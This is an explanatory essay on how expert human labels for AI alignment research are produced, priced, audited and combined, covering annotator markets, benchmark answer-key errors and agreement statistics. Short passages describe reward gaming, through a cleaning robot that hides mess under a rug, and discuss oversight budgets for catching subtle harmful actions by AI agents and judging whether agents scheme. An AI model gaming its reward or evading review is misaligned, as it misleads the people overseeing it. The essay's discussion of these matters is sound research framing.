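# Expert human labels for AI alignment experiments: how they are produced, multiplied and simulated

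## Why alignment research needs expert labels and why they are scarce

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it relies on human judgements of AI outputs, such as whether a proof is sound or which of two research plans is better. A judgement of a single item is called a label, and an expert label is one that takes specialist training to make well. Specialists are few and slow, and they often disagree, so researchers look for ways to get more use out of each judgement they buy.

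Security flaws in software, for example, are hard to label because code can pass all its tests and still let an attacker in. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) showed a team of 18 software developers pairs of Python snippets, one with a known vulnerability and the other a repaired version. Three developers judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each, and the majority decided. They called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure. With a tie counted as half right, their accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Those two figures imply that when the developers did choose, they were right about 87% of the time. They mostly failed to see a difference, yet none of their security answers came with low confidence. Averaged over all the kinds of task in the study, three opinions cost $6.10 per pair at California's minimum wage.

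Security specialists earn more than the minimum wage, and their work takes longer. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each security report takes three or four members of a seven-person team 30 minutes to three hours each. By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021), a literature review, cites an estimate that an hour of security review covers 500 lines of code, while most modern systems have millions.

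AI has since made flaws much easier to find, so the backlog is now in checking them. On November 2, 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed 37,966 candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software over the previous year. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), each review takes substantial work, because the reviewers reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for existing fixes and write a report for the software's maintainers. They confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate is known only because of the reviews, and it may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, since Anthropic sends the more severe ones for review first.

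### Annotators and gold labels

An annotator is the person or model that gives a label. The gold label is the one an experiment treats as true, even if it is wrong. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the gold labels came from a static analyser, a program that scans code for dangerous patterns without running it. A developer who noticed a flaw that the analyser missed would have scored lower for it. Several language models scored above 95% on the same pairs, but their scores may partly reflect skill at agreeing with the analyser.

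Gold labels in this field are often wrong. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) reports that 25% to 60% of "vulnerable" labels were correct in datasets that nobody had verified by hand, compared with 94% in one carefully hand-labelled set. However, only one of the three hand-labelled sets in the comparison reached high accuracy. *VulValidate* (2026) cites an audit of 100 "vulnerable" functions from each of three well-known datasets, which found real vulnerabilities in 39, 47 and 65 of them. The dataset with 47 was Devign, which had taken some 600 person-hours to label. Its labellers had judged whole code changes, and many of the changes they marked as security fixes fixed no vulnerability. Such audits typically cover only 50 to 100 functions per dataset, because checking a label properly can require hours of work to get the code running.

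### How labels train a model and measure it

The usual way to train a language model on human preferences runs as follows:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. An annotator picks the better one.
3. Developers collect many such choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the first model towards answers that score higher.

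In its common form the reward model gives each answer a number r, and the difference between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, but they still need the labels.

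A reward model reduces the number of expert labels that training requires. Without one, Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, needed on the order of 100,000 grades to train small models to write short stories and plans for alignment experiments. A stronger language model played the expert and graded every output. Ye and Benton describe training directly on expert grades as impractical. But using a reward model risks over-optimisation, where its scores keep rising while the quality the expert cares about falls.

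Researchers also use expert labels to measure results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models from OpenAI and other companies on 220 tasks from professional work. Experts from the relevant occupation compared a model's output with a human professional's without being told which was which, and the main result is how often the model won or tied. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed 71% of the time.

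Errors in the gold labels distort measurements directly. If a tenth of the labels in a right-or-wrong test are mistaken, a flawless model scores 90%, and a model that has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes can beat it. Measurement and training also compete for the same experts. When Ye and Benton updated their reward model through its prompt, they used most of the expert grades to choose between versions of the model and watch for over-optimisation, which left few for teaching it.

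### Tasks with an automatic check and fuzzy tasks

For some tasks, a program can give the label at almost no cost per item. Unit tests check code, an answer key checks a sum and a proof checker checks a formal proof. Much of AI models' recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from training with such checks as the reward. A fuzzy task is one whose results no program or answer key can check, so somebody has to judge them.

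Alignment research contains many fuzzy tasks, which machines cannot reliably check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, is concerned with those "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Its main example, set out in a companion post, is the overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). This estimate depends on many smaller judgements, and there is no answer key to check it against. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher on the institute's alignment team, points to a shortage of alignment tasks on which feedback from real outcomes would be safe. Giving a model a real chance to do serious harm would show whether it takes the chance, but the test would be too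 dangerous to run.

Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about a large part of the field. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he compares much alignment work to biology, physics or computer science, where human evaluation has a decent record, and distinguishes it from work that looks more like philosophy or futurism. This seems right for an experiment on whether a training method lowers the rate of deception on a fixed test, but less so for deciding whether the test measures deception at all. Even where Carlsmith is right, he defends the quality of expert evaluation, which can still be slow and expensive, as it is in biology, where trained biologists read each other's work.

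### Too costly to judge, or too hard?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) introduced the phrase "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI where direct human judgement falls short. Its example is an office-cleaning robot. The designers would like to reward the robot according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but "we don't have enough time to provide such oversight for every training example". Training therefore has to use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can do well on that signal by sweeping the mess under the rug.

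"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes showing the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts. From those attempts, the robot would learn which easier-to-obtain signals predict the reward, and under what conditions. It might learn that asking "is the room clean?" approximates the full inspection well, and later that looking for dirt is even easier and nearly as good. In the version the paper calls most interesting, the robot chooses which attempts to have inspected. The robot would then no longer benefit from hiding the mess, because doing so breaks the link between the easier signal and the full inspection.

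Later authors often use "scalable oversight" to mean something else. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. They studied this through sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts check the result. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, lists both the cost of frequent evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate as difficulties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) attributes the later meaning to the 2016 paper, although the user in that paper could inspect everything the cleaning robot does.

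Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024) that cost is the more central difficulty. People could understand almost any single action of an AI system given enough time, but the system takes too many actions for each to get that much. A project therefore has to set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a problem the reviewers will catch. Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early powerful systems that are not far smarter than people. It would be surprising if such a system could do something harmful that a whole project's budget could not uncover, but much less surprising if a reviewer with twenty minutes missed it.

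A reply under the post gives the example of an AI agent that submits a change to a code base. The reviewer must judge how good the change is and whether it adds a vulnerability. The reviewer can read the tests and the agent's whole record of work, and does not need to know the best possible solution.

The argument has two limits. Shlegeris states the first, which is that for arbitrarily subtle actions, "we can't afford to check" and "we could never check" are equivalent. The second concerns the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. If human judgement errs in a consistent direction, more hours may only make people more confident in the same wrong answer. The developers in the code study may have missed the flaws because they needed more time, perhaps an hour per pair, or because they lacked the knowledge to see them at all. Distinguishing these explanations would take the research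 Shlegeris asks for, on how the quality of oversight changes with the resources put into it.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) treats the scarcity of expert labels as a matter of cost. It also uses security as its example, saying that labels that separate secure from subtly insecure code would be "extremely expensive". If cost is the constraint, how much a model can learn from each label matters. If larger models learn more from each one, developers may do better to buy far fewer labels than they do now, and much better ones.

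Shlegeris also separates two ways in which oversight of a fixed quality can fall short. With low throughput, the budget does not yield enough labels. With high latency, the labels arrive too late. Anthropic's backlog of unreviewed flaws is a throughput problem, and more reviewers would shrink it. Latency is harder to fix with money, because adding reviewers does not shorten a two-hour review. It matters when an agent must wait for approval before it acts, and when training continues during labelling, so that the labels describe a model that has since changed. Mallen and Belrose met a related delay with a method that picks the most informative examples for labelling. It can pick them only after a first stage of training, so the run stops while the experts work. The wait can be much longer. The curl project announced, under the title *curl summer of bliss*, that it would handle no vulnerability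 reports in July 2026, so anyone who found a flaw on July 1 had to wait until August 3 to report it.

### What a set of labels costs

The price of a set of usable labels follows from five quantities:

total cost = (items × annotators per item × hours per judgement × hourly rate) / share of labels that survive quality checks

Dividing by the share of labels kept accounts for the discarded labels, which experimenters usually still pay for. That share can be low. When Liu and colleagues asked which of two solutions developers would rather use, they started with 309 coding tasks and ended with 145 pairs on which the three annotators did not conflict.

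As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a team wants gold labels for 1,000 pairs of code snippets. Three security specialists judge each pair, each judgement takes half an hour, the rate is $150 an hour, and the team keeps three quarters of the labels. The judgements cost 1,000 × 3 × 0.5 × $150 = $225,000, and dividing by 0.75 to allow for discarded labels gives $300,000, or $300 per pair. Ten specialists who each spare five hours a week would need 40 weeks to complete the 2,000 hours of work, a delay that the formula leaves out. Collecting 100,000 labels to train on directly, with one specialist per item and the other numbers unchanged, would cost $10 million.

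Of the five quantities, hours per judgement probably varies most. For *Automatically Extracting Subroutine Summary Descriptions from Unstructured Comments* (2019), five programmers each marked the summary in the comments of 1,000 functions. Each programmer took 5.8 hours, or about 21 seconds a function, at $30 an hour. The paper estimated that labelling a million functions this way would cost $870,000, which it called prohibitive.

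In *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues found that an expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, and they estimated that it cost $86 at median wages. They used three outputs per task and three graders per output. Over 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 judgements, or about 3,600 hours and $170,000 for each model tested. The hours are probably somewhat too high, since a grader who returns to a familiar task should be quicker. The wage is too low, as they acknowledge, because they recruited unusually experienced people. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised that rate for civil rights attorneys. At that rate, 3,600 hours would cost more than $1.4 million.

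## Recruiting, paying and checking human specialists

A research team can hire a lawyer for $400 an hour, but it still has to test whether the lawyer can do the task, teach the lawyer the rules and check the labels. Careful projects also check the reviewers' work. These steps can cost more than the labelling itself.

### From forty contractors to an expert market

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on labels from about 40 contractors. OpenAI found them through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. It tested how well candidates recognised potentially harmful text and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different groups. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect such data, the screening mainly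 looked at whether candidates agreed with the developers. Those who passed got training, written instructions for each task and access to a shared chat room where OpenAI answered their questions. Nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree, but the work required no particular subject knowledge, and one example prompt was a request for a story about a wise frog.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without the test, to see whether people who had produced none of the training data would like the models' outputs. This group did like them. Its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, while the tested labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time. The test may still have been worthwhile, because it selected people who noticed harm, and people can easily agree on a shallow reading. Agreement between recruits is therefore probably a poor measure of screening.

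*WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by browsing the web, checked labellers more directly. The researchers completed about 100 tasks themselves and gave the same ones to every labeller who compared answers. Labellers agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. The researchers also gave candidates a paid trial of a few hours and checked that work by hand. Each comparison took about ten minutes, and they paid by the hour, which removes the reward for rushing. The busiest five of some 56 contractors provided around half the data, so losing a few people could have changed the dataset considerably.

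According to *Decoding Alignment*, OpenAI published no such details for GPT-4 and its successors. Outsiders learn about the current market mostly from journalists, job advertisements and the companies that sell the data. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Outlier as middlemen between specialists and laboratories. In The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Lora Kelley reported that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each per day, equal to 20 minutes' pay for the attorney at $400 an hour, so most contractors must work short hours or for far less than the headline rates.

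Scale AI claims a larger network, with more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to Josh Dzieza's feature for The Verge, which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). That figure probably counts sign-ups rather than people at work. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British data-work platform, according to PYMNTS.

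Advertised pay varies widely by profession. A Mercor posting, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, offers $50 to $60 an hour. PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports rates of up to $120 for software engineers and $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics. Mercor pays poets $150, according to *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler interview with the company's chief executive. Rates also differ between platforms. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which draws on the platforms' public job boards, listed Surge AI at $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance, and Volga Partners at $24. The category is broad, so some of the gap must reflect different work, but a buyer can still learn little about an expert from the hourly rate.

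Estimates of what laboratories spend are rough. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruitment company's blog post, cites a Time magazine investigation for a figure of roughly $1 billion a year at each major laboratory. The Verge's entry for the Online Journalism Awards gives an estimate of $10 billion a year for the data and workers that Mercor supplies. That seems too high for Mercor alone, since payments to contractors of $4 million a day come to about $1.5 billion a year, so the estimate may cover the whole industry.

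### Testing and training people for one task

A degree or job title is an imperfect guide to whether somebody can label a particular kind of item. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted descriptions of about 400 words for video clips of around six seconds, covering the people and objects in the shot, the setting, the movement, the layout of the frame and the camera work. Ordinary crowd workers lacked the vocabulary. They mistook a building distorted by a fisheye lens for a circular tower, and called a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while the lens zooms the other way, a "weird warping effect".

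The team spent a year agreeing on definitions with more than 100 filmmakers, game designers and other professionals. "Bird's-eye view", for instance, came to mean only a view from straight above. More than 600 people applied, and the team recruited mainly those with professional experience of making video. Applicants sat multiple-choice exams on over 150 videos, with a pass mark of 90%. Most professionals reached 80–90% within two or three exams. Anyone still below 90% after three attempts at a section had to leave. A few non-professionals, including some of the paper's authors, reached a professional level after more than three months of training. In this project, at least, a professional background mostly predicted how fast somebody would learn.

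Cen and colleagues give several counts of those who got through, from about 30 to about 100. Only about 20 went on to work on the descriptions, and about eight of those became reviewers. Before promotion, they labelled individual features, such as camera angle, in more than 300 videos. They then practised on 100 reference descriptions that the team had written and checked. The team encouraged trainees to object when they thought an official answer was wrong, which helped it check those answers with little extra effort.

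A new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on exams they had not seen before. This was the project's largest single cost, ahead of the annotation itself, and the main reason why the team stopped at about 4,000 videos. The formula for label costs in the previous section has no place for such an expense, because training costs the same however many labels follow. With training included, it becomes:

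cost per usable label = (people trained × cost of training each) / usable labels + cost of labelling and review per usable label

The project paid annotators a base of $3 per video and reviewers $1.50 to $3.50. If training cost $1,000 per person per month, an invented but modest figure, then training the 20 or so people who reached the description stage would have cost $30,000 to $60,000, or $7.50 to $15 for each of the 4,000 videos. If the team had wanted only 400 videos, the same training would have cost $75 to $150 per video. Many alignment experiments need only a few hundred expert labels, so training on this scale is hard to justify unless several experiments share the same annotators.

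Commercial platforms can be much quicker. Mercor asks its generalists for a résumé, a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer and a brief paid assessment. It accepts current master's students, or people with two to three years' experience and a bachelor's degree "from a prestigious institution", and calls them all experts in its posting. This screening may be enough for the advertised job, which is writing research questions. But a team that buys "expert labels" from such a pool should find out what test the experts passed and whether it resembled the team's own task.

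### Paying for accuracy and auditing the reviewers

In the video project, people first marked features that are easy to miss, such as camera shake, and a model drafted a description from those marks. A trained annotator then wrote a critique that stated what was wrong or missing and how to fix it. The model used the critique to rewrite the description, and the annotator revised the critique if errors remained, though one round was enough in 95% of cases.

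This took 15 minutes per video, apparently not counting the earlier marking. Crowd workers took just as long to write a description from scratch, so the model's help saved no time per video, but the corrected descriptions were 3.7 times as long (405 words against 110) and more accurate. On a five-point scale, the crowd workers' descriptions averaged 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the corrected versions 5.0. The perfect average deserves some caution because the raters were the project's own best annotators, who had learned the same definitions as the people they were rating.

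Annotators earned $30 for a set of ten videos. They gained $5 if their accuracy reached 90% on every task. They lost $5 if it fell to 70% on any task, $10 if it fell to 50%, and $15 if it fell to 30%. At 15 minutes per video, the base pay comes to $12 an hour, far below what Mercor offers generalists. An annotator who earned the bonus received $10 more than one who fell to 70% on a task, which is equal to 50 minutes' base pay. Annotators so had a financial reason to spend up to five more minutes on each video if that would prevent the errors.

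Reviewers checked every critique and every finished description. Their pay rose from $15 for a set with almost no mistakes to $35 for a set that included a task with accuracy of 30% or below. With a flat fee, a reviewer could earn just as much by approving everything unread. Paying for corrections tempts reviewers to change work that was right, so the project let annotators see the changes and appeal to the managers, who also wrote the paper. The managers also audited reviewers at random. A reviewer whose work had major problems had to redo the batch, and three such incidents led to suspension. Nobody audited the managers, whose reading of the definitions served as the gold label.

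The extra review made the critiques much more useful for training. Cen and colleagues trained an open model on critiques from either before or after the review, then measured how often it could tell a corrected description from its faulty draft. Accuracy was 73.1% with the unreviewed critiques and 89.8% with the reviewed ones, where guessing would give 50%. Some of the gain may come from the reviewed critiques matching the test items more closely, since those items had gone through the same review.

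### Annotators who secretly use AI

Data companies that sell human judgement forbid their workers to use AI for it, but some workers do so anyway. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had caught contractors using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Futurism. Dzieza describes a retail specialist who had to write requests that a model would fail. The time limit for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to change her request so that they would fail it. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the text sounded machine-written and, if so, to make it sound more human.

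Nobody knows how often specialists have chatbots do their labeling, because companies learn only of the cases they catch. In an alignment experiment, this can do more damage than a few bad labels. If the experiment asks whether specialists can spot a model's mistakes, a specialist who pastes each item into a chatbot turns it into a test of one model by another, and the researchers will still report the result as human performance. Test items with known answers, like the ones in *WebGPT*, do not reliably expose this, since a good chatbot gets many of them right. Monitoring software can help only while it is running.

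The video project had some protection because its annotators used a model openly and were paid for finding what it had missed. When Cen and colleagues trained a model on critiques from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had access to the video, it recognised the better description with 62.0% accuracy, compared with 89.8% when trained on reviewed human critiques. Reviewers would probably have noticed an annotator who submitted critiques that poor, but this safeguard will weaken as models improve at the task.

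### Projects that stop without warning

A writer whom Dzieza calls Katya enjoyed a Mercor project in which she wrote ideal chatbot answers and listed what made them ideal. The project paused after two days, and within days a supervisor announced that it was over. A later project was almost identical, but it paid $8 an hour less and also required her to make the model fail, with no extra time. In Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes work interfaces, chat channels and documents that disappeared without explanation. She lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Longreads also includes Mercor's reply that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible. According to Futurism, the company once dismissed thousands of labellers, then rehired them for a similar project at much lower pay.

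These accounts describe working conditions and do not measure label accuracy, but they suggest how it could suffer. If specialists need one and a half to three months to learn a task properly, a two-week project ends before anyone is fully trained. Specialists also have a reason to rush when work is scarce. On Katya's second project, managers would announce new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone in the channel raced through them until none were left.

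Fear of dismissal can also lead workers to under-report their hours. A television writer in Dzieza's feature read instructions with the timer off, and when a task ran over its limit he stopped the timer and finished it unpaid. A team that planned its next study from those records would underestimate the hours each judgement takes, and might conclude that a tighter limit had done no harm.

Workers on these projects usually do not know who the client is or what the labels are for. InstructGPT's labellers could ask the researchers what they wanted, but a specialist who cannot ask has to guess how to label borderline cases, and two good specialists may guess differently.

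### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

Specialists also write tests, which give a laboratory gold labels it can reuse until models catch up. GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) is a set of graduate-level questions intended to be "Google-proof". Scale Labs now counts it among the benchmarks on which leading models match or exceed human performance, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists its Diamond version under legacy evaluations. Such a test no longer separates the best models from one another, and when a model's answer differs from the key, the model may well be right.

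The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam as a harder test for models that had caught up with earlier ones. Nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI. AI World reports that the makers accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes on each written justification.

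Selecting for questions that models fail also selects for questions with wrong answer keys, because a correct response to such a question counts as a failure. Let e be the share of submitted questions with a wrong key, and a the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly. If the models never happen to match a wrong key, then:

share of wrong keys after selection = e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

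If e is 10% and a is 80%, both invented values, the share of wrong keys rises from 10% to 36%. If the models improve until they answer 95% of the sound questions, the share reaches 69%. Each surviving question therefore needs more checking as models improve, and five minutes seems a very short time to do it.

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam using human review and AI analysis. It found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, judging by published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The audit may have misjudged some answers, since a paper can contradict a correct answer. FutureHouse also called some questions gotcha or trivia-style. AI World gives the example of a question that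 asked for the rarest noble gas, as a fraction of terrestrial matter, in a particular year.

The benchmark's makers invited the public to report errors until March 21, 2025, and removed every error that participants had correctly flagged, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. They finalized a set of 2,500 questions that April, but many faults remained. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists judge each question, answer and justification separately, while several models attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then made the decision and passed only 668 questions (27%) without changes.

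For faulty questions that seemed fixable, two independent teams of specialists proposed repairs and internal experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, in some cases because experts disagreed or because the auditors lacked the right specialism. Each is tagged with the kind of specialist who could settle it. The auditors approved questions conservatively and some of the uncertain ones may be sound, so the result does not mean that 73% of the answers were wrong.

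Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised test. They gained 30 to 40 points on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the original errors had hidden some of the models' ability. This is probably mostly right, but the auditors also used model answers as evidence when looking for faults, so some repairs may have moved the answer key towards answers that models tend to give. The two independent repair teams reduce that risk but don't remove it.

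A refined version of the exam, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis uses it in its main index and has moved the original to its legacy list. A smaller set is cheaper to check thoroughly, but its accuracy still depends on how much time experts spend on each question.

Requiring specialists to do more work before submitting can catch some errors earlier. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a collection of expert-written mathematics questions, required contributors to write out full solutions, solely to make them think their answers through. This exposed mistakes in several answers, which the contributors corrected. After collection, all the contributors could read and discuss one another's questions and solutions, which led to more corrections, some of them major. A language model then looked for inconsistencies and faulty reasoning. Finally,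 contributors rechecked their own questions that no model had solved, where the formula above predicts the most wrong answer keys. Contributors may miss the same mistake twice, so a second specialist would help most on those questions.

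## When experts disagree: turning several judgements into one label

A second specialist can catch a colleague's mistake, but when the two disagree, the team still needs one label. The best way to choose it depends on why their answers differ. One specialist may have misread the item or may be less reliable, or the question may have no settled answer.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It can be high simply because most items deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two mathematicians, A and B, each judge the same 100 proofs, with these invented results:

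| | B: sound | B: flawed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: sound | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A: flawed | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They give the same verdict on 90 proofs, so raw agreement is 90%. But each of them calls 90% of the proofs sound. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would still say "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the proofs and "flawed" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Kappa (κ) compares the agreement above chance with the most there could have been:

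κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If the experiment is about finding flawed proofs, the kappa of 0.44 is more useful here than the 90% raw agreement, because the mathematicians agreed on only five of the 15 proofs that either of them called flawed. If each had called half the proofs flawed, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from datasets with different mixes of labels are therefore hard to compare, and it helps when researchers publish the whole table.

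When annotators choose the better of two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement, minus 1. The 71% agreement between professionals in *GDPval* would give a kappa of 0.42 if there were no ties.

Two annotators can also agree and both be wrong. If each is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then on a two-way choice:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

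If two equally accurate annotators make independent errors on a binary label, 68% agreement corresponds to each being right 80% of the time, and 53% agreement to about 62%. Annotators who share a misconception agree more often, so this calculation overestimates their accuracy.

### Majority votes and the Dawid–Skene method

The simplest way to combine labels is a majority vote. If three annotators are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. With five annotators, it is right 94% of the time. Voting helps much less when annotators are close to guessing. If each is right 62% of the time, a majority of three is right only about 68% of the time.

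A vote also counts a poor annotator's label as much as a good one's. If one specialist is right 95% of the time and two colleagues are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 82% of the time, so the team would do better to use only the specialist's labels. Usually, though, the team doesn't know who the good annotator is, because it has no gold labels to test the annotators against.

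Dawid and Skene addressed this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). Their example was medical: five anaesthetists had rated 45 patients' fitness for an anaesthetic on a four-point scale, and they did not always agree. The method estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together:

1. Start with a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote on each item.
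2. Treat the guess as the truth and count how often each annotator gives each label to items of each true class. This yields a table of error rates for each annotator.
3. Use those tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for each item, giving more weight to annotators who now look reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to a class is proportional to how common the class is, multiplied by each annotator's chance of giving the label they gave if that class were the true one:

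P(true class k | labels) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(label₁ | k) × θ₂(label₂ | k) × …

Here π(k) is the share of items in class k, and θ₁(label₁ | k) is annotator 1's chance of giving that label to an item of class k.

Suppose 20% of code snippets contain a security flaw. One reviewer catches 90% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe snippets. Two others each catch 50% of flaws and raise false alarms on 10% of safe snippets. The first reviewer calls a snippet flawed, and the other two call it safe. The weight for "flawed" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045, and the weight for "safe" is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0324. The probability that the snippet is flawed is therefore 58%, although the majority called it safe. The two weaker reviewers miss so many flaws that their "safe" labels are weak evidence.

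The multiplication is valid only if annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Two reviewers who learned from the same misleading guide will make the same mistakes. Their agreement then raises the method's estimate of their skill, so their labels get more weight and those of a colleague who was right get less. Hard items cause a similar problem, because all the annotators tend to get them wrong.

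The method also needs enough annotators to label the same items. With two annotators and two possible labels, the table of their verdicts gives three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns (two error rates for each annotator and the share of items in one class). With three annotators, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns. In practice, each annotator also needs to label many items, or the estimated error rates will mostly reflect chance.

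Finally, the method assumes that every item has one true label. That is reasonable for a security flaw, but if specialists disagree because they value different things, the method treats the minority's values as mistakes.

Medicine has both kinds of disagreement. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had 262 physicians write criteria for grading answers to health questions. Physicians also judged whether answers met given criteria, and they differed enough that GPT-4.1, now an old model, matched their verdicts better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. OpenAI also released a version of the test restricted to 34 criteria validated by agreement among physicians. This version's scores are easier to trust, but it leaves out advice on which good doctors differ.

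### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

AI safety researchers disagree even more when judging research plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models predict which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. To get labels, they first had to find proposals on which researchers' preferences were reasonably consistent.

The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for Anthropic's Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. The model then wrote new proposals, and several rounds of selection left three for each of 45 questions, 135 in total.

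Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. Each researcher read the three proposals alone, scored them from 1 to 5, and stated weak, medium or strong confidence for the set. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, after which everyone submitted revised scores.

To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Two researchers who talked each other into the same opinion could not raise the figure that way, because the comparison was always with people who had missed their conversation. Agreement on proposals written for the same question was as follows:

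| Stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Working alone, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely more than random guessing would produce. Agreement across all confidence levels fell slightly after discussion. It rose to 68% only when discussion was combined with a filter for strong confidence. The filter without discussion gave 59%, and because the 68% is based on only 58 comparisons, the difference between 59% and 68% could be due to chance.

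Baig and colleagues also tested whether averaging scores would improve agreement as much as discussion did. They took the strong-confidence preferences from before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement was 57%, no better than without averaging, which they take as a sign that discussion adds information. This is plausible, but researchers could revise their confidence as well as their scores, so some of the gain may come from researchers no longer claiming strong confidence in opinions they found they couldn't defend.

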